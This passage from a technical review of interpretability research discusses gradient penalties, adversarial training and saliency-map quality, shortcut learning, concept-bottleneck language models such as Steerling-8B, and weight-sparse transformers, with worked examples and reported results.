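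Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalize the gradient at every input, so they need no annotator. If L is the prediction error on an example, training minimizes the sum over all examples of

L + λ Σ_d (∂L/∂x_d)²

Drucker and Le Cun had introduced this penalty in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez used it as a defence against adversarial examples, because many attacks follow the same gradient. An attacker who may change each input by up to ε can raise the error by roughly

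ε Σ_d |∂L/∂x_d|

Suppose each of the 784 pixels in a digit has a gradient of only 0.01. An attack that changes every pixel by ε = 0.1 can then raise the error by 0.78, enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 82 to 37 percent. If the gradients are smaller, the same attack raises the error less.

In experiments on digits, house numbers and letters, the penalized networks were generally the most accurate on strongly altered images designed to fool other networks. They seemed more vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. Each training step took slightly more than twice as long as usual.

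A small gradient doesn't guarantee robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier copy. On digits and letters, the gradients of the error became so small that the attack usually left the images unchanged. But images altered to fool other networks misled the distilled network at least as often as they misled an undefended one.

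Ross and Doshi-Velez expected a network with clearer gradients to have more understandable adversarial examples. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at images altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, and named the digits they found most plausible. The table shows how often they chose the network's wrong answer, and how often that answer counted as a reasonable mistake.

| Network | Same answer: digits | Same answer: house numbers | Reasonable: digits | Reasonable: house numbers |
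|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |

The differences in reasonable mistakes between the ordinary and penalized networks were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The measure was rather generous, since it also counted images that people found unrecognizable as reasonable mistakes. Still, participants described some altered digits as fairly convincing, and Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest that such adversarial examples might serve as explanations.

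They found the penalized networks' gradient maps smoother and more intuitive, but say they cannot support this with numbers. They also object to SmoothGrad and similar methods because these hide the network's sensitivity. If a map is noisy because the network is oversensitive, they would rather make the network less sensitive than smooth the map.

### Why adversarial training makes maps clearer

Adversarial training minimizes the error after an attack, which for small changes is approximately L + ε Σ_d |∂L/∂x_d|. It therefore also acts as a gradient penalty, but with absolute values instead of squares. A map with four gradients of 0.1 has the same sum of squares (0.04) as a map with one gradient of 0.2 and three zeros, but its sum of absolute values is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Adversarial training favours the second map, so it tends to concentrate the map on fewer pixels. It also makes the network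 rely less on non-robust features, whose gradients look like noise to a person.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measures these effects on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). It also tests a smoothing block added to the adversarially trained network. The block blurs the feature maps after an early layer, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the original maps.

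The table gives each network's accuracy and two measures of its raw gradient maps. The Gini index is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. ROAD is the deletion test that fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours, and a higher score here is better.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
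| Clothing | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Clothing | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
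| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the error rate on clothing and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, it raised the error rate from 3.7 to 29.2 percent and still left the network easy to attack.

Gradients should be more faithful in a less erratic network because they should remain a good approximation over larger changes, such as the deletion of a pixel. The ROAD scores offer some support for this. Adversarial training raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but lowered it slightly on clothing. It made little difference for raw gradients. The largest gain, from the smoothing block on ImageNette, is hard to interpret because Song and colleagues found that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD score.

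On the other hand, the raw gradient already gives the exact effect of very small changes to the input in any network, however noisy the map looks, so in that sense it can't become more faithful. Adversarial training produces a clearer map, but of a different network, and we learn nothing new from that map about the original, more accurate network.

Adversarial training also made the maps less stable in one respect. Bhusal and colleagues altered images slightly and compared how much the maps changed with how much the logits changed. On all three datasets, the raw gradient maps changed more relative to the logits after adversarial training. The smoothing block reduced this relative change, but it remained larger than in the ordinary network.

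Clearer maps don't necessarily mean a simpler calculation, either. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small, an older language model, with and without adversarial changes to its numerical representations of words. He then looked for the smallest set of internal connections that could reproduce one ability, completing a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Recovering 95 percent of this ability took 2,000 connections in the adversarially trained model and 16,000 in the other. Recovering 70 percent took 1,000 connections in the adversarially trained model but only 512 in the other, so the ordinary model was simpler at that level. When Elimadi repeated the training on another collection of text, the adversarially trained model needed fewer connections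 at both levels.

### What 65 students thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed raw gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps for 20 images from the clothing and CIFAR-10 data, one map from each of the three networks, without knowing which network was which. The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that, based on the explanation, they trusted the classification.

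| Training | Sufficient | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 |

When the students compared the three maps side by side, 58 percent chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, and 15 percent chose the ordinary network's.

These ratings measure plausibility. The students saw only an image and a map, so they could not check what the network depends on, and nobody asked them to predict its outputs. On the same two datasets, the ROAD scores of the three networks' raw gradients differed by at most 0.04, so the ratings rose a lot while measured faithfulness barely changed.

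The trust ratings are more worrying. On ordinary images, the smoothed network makes about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary network, yet the students trusted its classifications more. Their trust would be more justified if they expected someone to tamper with the images, but the statement didn't mention attacks.

### Simplifying the network instead of the map

Mehrpanah and colleagues tried to measure what a simpler map leaves out. They treat SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and similar methods as taking the gradient of a surrogate, a smoother function g that stands in for the network f. The explanation gap is the difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

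∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² dx

Raw gradients have a gap of zero because they use the network itself. For most other methods nobody can write down g, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the gap indirectly, by comparing how finely brightness varies in the method's map and in the raw gradient and taking the difference. The table compares their ReLU network with the one whose ReLUs they rounded.

| Method | Gap in ReLU network | Gap in rounded network |
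|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 |

With a ReLU network, a user has to choose between a noisy saliency map and one that differs from the network's gradient. Smoothing the ReLUs before training makes the raw gradient simpler, so it can serve as the map unchanged.

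To round the lending network's ReLU, we can replace ReLU(z) with (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows. With β = 10, the gradient for the applicant at (0.51, 0.5) changes from (0, 4) to about (1.9, 2.1). SmoothGrad gave nearly the same numbers for the original network, but now they are the exact gradient of the network that makes the decision. Rounding can also change the decision. An applicant at (0.3, 0.3) got the loan with a score of 0.2, but the rounded network gives a score of −0.08 and refuses it. Retraining might correct this, though not necessarily for every applicant.

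A gap near zero, such as the 0.000 for guided backpropagation, doesn't mean that the method's map matches the gradient, because two maps can vary equally finely while marking different pixels. To make the comparison fair, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once the networks reached a preset accuracy, so their main results don't show how much lower a rounded network's best accuracy might be.

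### Getting the right map for the wrong reason

The main objection to training on explanations is that a network can learn to produce the wanted map while it continues to use the forbidden feature. We can build such a network by changing how the lending network uses the secret code, x3:

f = 4 min(x1, x2) − 1 + 8 ReLU(x3 − 0.25) − 8 ReLU(x3 − 0.75)

The last two terms add 0 when x3 is 0 and 4 when x3 is 1, so everyone who enters the code gets a loan. But the score changes with x3 only between 0.25 and 0.75, and x3 is always 0 or 1 for a real applicant, so the gradient for x3 is zero for every applicant. The penalty would therefore be zero even if an annotator marked x3 as irrelevant on every form.

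Integrated gradients would expose this network, since it gives the code an attribution of 4 when the baseline is an applicant with nothing and no code. The example also doesn't show that training would find such a solution, and training evidently didn't find one in the decoy experiment of Ross and colleagues.

Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in practice. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognize the clothing. A shortcut matched the correct class in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images. It was either a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. They then compared four additions to training, all of which use a mask that marks the clothing:

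- Sufficiency also trains the network on images that show only the clothing.
- Uncertainty trains it to give every class the same probability when the clothing is hidden.
- Invariance penalizes attribution outside the clothing.
- Alignment rewards a gradient map that matches the mask.

Only Invariance and Alignment act on the explanation. To measure behaviour, Dembinsky and colleagues used test images in which the shortcut was random. They also subtracted the network's accuracy on images with only the shortcut from its accuracy on images with only the clothing. For example, a network that scores 70 percent on clothing alone and 40 percent on the shortcut alone gets 30 points. A negative result means the network is more accurate with the shortcut alone than with the clothing alone.

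Invariance and Alignment increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The two methods that changed the training images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and Sufficiency produced the clearest gains. Sufficiency also shifted the networks most reliably from the shortcut to the clothing, though it improved the maps only modestly. In the main results, Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the same test images, so even these gains may be somewhat overstated.

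The improvement appeared in maps made with raw gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but it was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. We would expect this if training had changed the gradients more than the network's response to larger changes in the image.

When a patch matched the class 95 percent of the time, combining all four methods improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the clothing, and moved the maps toward the clothing. Yet the maps did worse in a deletion test. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted more than the network's behaviour, and so understated how much it still depended on the patch. The ordinary network's maps could score well on the same test because they highlighted the patch.

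The deletion scores should be interpreted with some caution. Sufficiency lowered them in many settings, although it improved behaviour. Its training images had the same neutral fill that the test used to delete pixels, which might have affected the result, but adding noise to the pixels instead of filling them led to similar conclusions.

Gradient penalties look much worse in these results than they did on the decoy digits, perhaps partly because of the form of the penalty. Ross and colleagues penalize the size of the gradient at the marked features, whereas Invariance penalizes only the share of attribution outside the clothing. If the patch and the clothing each have a total gradient of 2, half the attribution is in the wrong place. A network can reduce that to 10 percent by raising the clothing's gradient to 18, without responding any less to the patch. The penalty was also sometimes much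 smaller than the prediction error, contrary to Ross and colleagues' advice. However, Dembinsky and colleagues report that even weak penalties changed the maps and stronger ones added little.

An engineer who already has masks could therefore start by training on images that show only the object, then check the result by changing the shortcut. This works best for patches and backgrounds, which a mask can remove. A tint also covers the object, so it remains in the masked images. None of the four methods handled tints reliably.

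## Language models built to be interpretable

Tree regularization needs an estimator that grows with the network, which makes it impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. Researchers have instead changed the architecture of language models. Some researchers make the model base its predictions on concepts that people can name, while others remove most of its connections so that the rest are easier to trace.

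Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey such designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical computation path, so that changing a component directly changes the model's output. A tree extracted from the lending network doesn't meet this criterion, because editing the tree doesn't change any loan decisions. It would meet the criterion if the lender used the tree to make those decisions.

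### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck for classifiers in 2020. The network first estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list applies to the input, then predicts the output from those estimates alone. Training therefore requires labels for the concepts as well as the outputs. A loan model might estimate "stable income" and "sufficient savings", and a loan officer could correct an estimate they disagreed with and see the new decision.

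A concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem called concept leakage. The estimates are usually probabilities, and their exact values can encode other information. Suppose a network estimates "stable income" at 0.90 for most applicants who have one, but at 0.95 for those who have also entered the secret code from the earlier example. Both estimates round to the correct answer, yet the final step could grant a loan whenever the estimate exceeds 0.93. The explanation would then list income as the reason for a decision that depended on the code.

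Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 would remove this signal. But a strict bottleneck also discards useful information that the concepts don't cover, and Gao and colleagues note that accuracy often suffers. Hybrid designs therefore add a side channel that carries other information around the concepts. Gao and colleagues still classify these hybrids as intrinsic, but say the designs trade some fidelity for capability.

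### Two conditions for faithfulness

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, is a large recent hybrid with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it. Julius Adebayo, who supervised the project, also led the randomization tests of saliency maps and the study of planted shortcuts.

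Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement means the attribution predicts, within a chosen tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input or an internal variable. Validity means training has prepared the model for such alterations.

They argue that gradients fail on agreement, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and people usually want to know what happens if a feature is absent or very different. The loan applicant's gradient for income is zero, for example, even though they would lose the loan if their income fell a lot. Gradients would do better if the network were roughly linear over the change, but ordinary training doesn't encourage this.

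Deleting a feature and running the model again measures the larger change directly, but the measurement is usually invalid. Hooker and colleagues showed experimentally that a network trained only on intact images can perform badly on images with missing pixels.

Steerling's training addresses this by replacing a random share of the tokens with a special mask token, and the model learns to predict the hidden tokens. Masked words are therefore ordinary inputs for Steerling, but they would be unlike the training data of most language models, which learn only to predict the next token from the preceding ones.

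Madsen and colleagues compute input attributions using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The model is trained only on masks and whole words, not on the numerical blends between them, although the paper says it was trained on the states along the path from mask to word. As with the applicant's income, a word's attribution from standard integrated gradients need not equal the effect of masking that word alone. Masking the word and running the model again would answer the paper's question more directly.

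### How Steerling represents concepts

Like other transformers, Steerling computes a list of numbers, the hidden state h, for each position in the text. An output layer normally turns h directly into a logit for every possible token. Madsen and colleagues inserted a concept module before this layer, which splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Each concept has a direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers like h itself, and an activation between 0 and 1. The known part, k̂, adds up the directions of 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part, û, does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of token y splits in the same way:

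logit(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y contains the output layer's weights for that token. If a concept's activation is 0.8 and its full direction would add 2.5 to the logit, it contributes 2.

Steerling's final model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each prediction. A person can read a list of that length but can't follow how the 32 layers below produced the activations, so the model is not simulatable in Lipton's sense. Madsen and colleagues say they guarantee answers only to specified questions and don't claim to make every neuron understandable.

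To obtain the named concepts, they had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped similar tags, and had the language model name the groups. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion training passages. The training objective adds three penalties to the usual prediction error:

L = L_LM + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_rec + λ₃ L_indep

- L_LM is the error in predicting the masked tokens.
- L_concept compares the activations with the concept labels.
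- L_rec trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out of h.
- L_indep penalizes linear dependence between the known and unknown parts.

All three weights λ were 1 in the main training run. The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so L_concept uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Here k_t is the concept's activation at token t. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

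To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the predicted activations with the labels during training. They lowered the probability of replacement from 1 to 0.5, and later to 0, to prepare the model for use without labels. After that, the prediction error could again cause the activations to encode extra information. They acknowledge that an activation called "sports" might also encode gender. Its contribution would then be numerically correct, but its name would be incomplete.

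### What the exact sum leaves open

The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as the remainder. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the module.

Suppose one number in h is 5, with 2 coming from known concepts, 1 from unknown concepts and 2 from the residual. If someone removes the known concepts and keeps the residual fixed, the number falls to 3. If the model recalculates the residual instead, the residual rises to 4 and the number stays at 5. So Steerling's concepts meet the criterion for intrinsic components only if an edit keeps the residual fixed.

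Any set of directions would give an exact sum if a residual made up the difference, so the exactness is not evidence that the model relies on the named concepts. A better reason to think it does is that training randomly drops parts of the residual to discourage the model from using it.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual entirely from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, where guessing would give 25 percent. They judged the drop in accuracy too large and kept the residual.

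They measure how much of a prediction goes through the concept module by adding up the absolute values of the three contributions and calculating the share that comes from known and unknown concepts. Steerling's average was 87.6 percent before it was tuned to follow instructions and 89.3 percent afterward. This measure can overstate the module's role because it counts contributions that cancel out. If known concepts contribute 10, unknown concepts −10 and the residual 1, the measure is 20/21, or 95 percent, although the residual accounts for the whole net logit of 1. The measure also counts unknown concepts as explained, so it doesn't show how much the known concepts contribute on their own.

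### Testing the names and the controls

Madsen and colleagues gave nine people lists of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with a particular concept, and asked them to name the concept. In 55 percent of 303 responses, the person judged that the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17 percent that they were incoherent or noisy. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or lower.

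This is good evidence that many of the names suit the labelled text, but the participants didn't examine what the activations encode inside Steerling. To examine that, Madsen and colleagues found the tokens whose logits each concept raises most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5. This test could miss a hidden signal like the secret code, because the tokens might still fit the name.

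They also tested steering, which adds a concept's direction to the hidden states to make the model write about that concept. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. They averaged these ratings over 72 concepts.

| Model | Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training | None | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After main training | Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
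| After main training | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers steered the model. They attribute this to the model never having encountered such an intervention, which violates their own validity condition. The further training therefore included short phases that rewarded the model for activating an added concept and for producing words associated with it.

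The improvement shows that a model can learn to respond to steering. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the same concepts when it is not steered. Similarly, a network trained to produce a better saliency map may still use a forbidden feature.

Guide Labs ran all of these tests itself. It has released the models, so other researchers could check whether editing or removing a named concept has the expected effects and whether the activations contain hidden information.

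### The cost in capability

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of ordinary open models of similar size. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
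| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's score is about 11 percent below the other models' average before instruction tuning and 26 percent below it afterward. But the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation and different training data, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept module.

Madsen and colleagues make a fairer comparison using smaller models, which they trained on the same data with and without the module. They conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed penalty that does not grow with scale. One reason to expect this is that the list of concepts stays the same size as the model grows. The module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, but only 4 percent in Steerling.

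The results are encouraging, but they don't settle how much the module would worsen prediction as computation grows. The listed amounts of computation for the smaller concept models cover only a 31-fold range, and the largest is about 1/250 of Steerling's. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that, with unlimited computation, models with the module would predict text better than those without it. For models that predict the next token, the error is estimated to level off at 1.193 with the module and 1.857 without it. Madsen and colleagues note that the large concept list holds back the smallest models, which makes the later improvement look steeper. Comparing Steerling with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, would be a more direct test.

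Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go further and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. They report that their interpretable language models match equivalent ordinary ones. This result supports the general idea but isn't an independent check of Steerling. Madsen and colleagues also thank Barbiero for feedback on their paper.

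Barbiero and colleagues also set a stricter standard, that the output should change only if the concepts do. If a model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference. Steerling doesn't meet this standard, because its residual can change the output while every concept stays the same. Its fixed list of concepts gives separate training runs a common vocabulary, which partly addresses the problem that equally accurate models can have different explanations, but two runs could still give the same concept different weights.

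### Sparse weights without named concepts

OpenAI researchers took another approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers don't give the model a list of concepts, so they have to work out afterward what the neurons represent.

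For each of several simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still perform it. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. In its circuit, one neuron detects that a quotation has begun and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head, which copies information between positions, then carries the type of mark to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching one.

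On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. A circuit gives a more detailed explanation than Steerling's list of concepts because it follows the calculation from input to output. But each circuit covers one narrow task, and people still have to find and interpret it.

Sparse models also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal capability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser simplifies the circuits but makes the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

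Steerling is far larger than that, but the models it was benchmarked against are much weaker than the best models of 2026. The best models are still trained without a concept bottleneck or sparse weights of this kind, as far as their developers have disclosed, so explaining them requires post-hoc methods.
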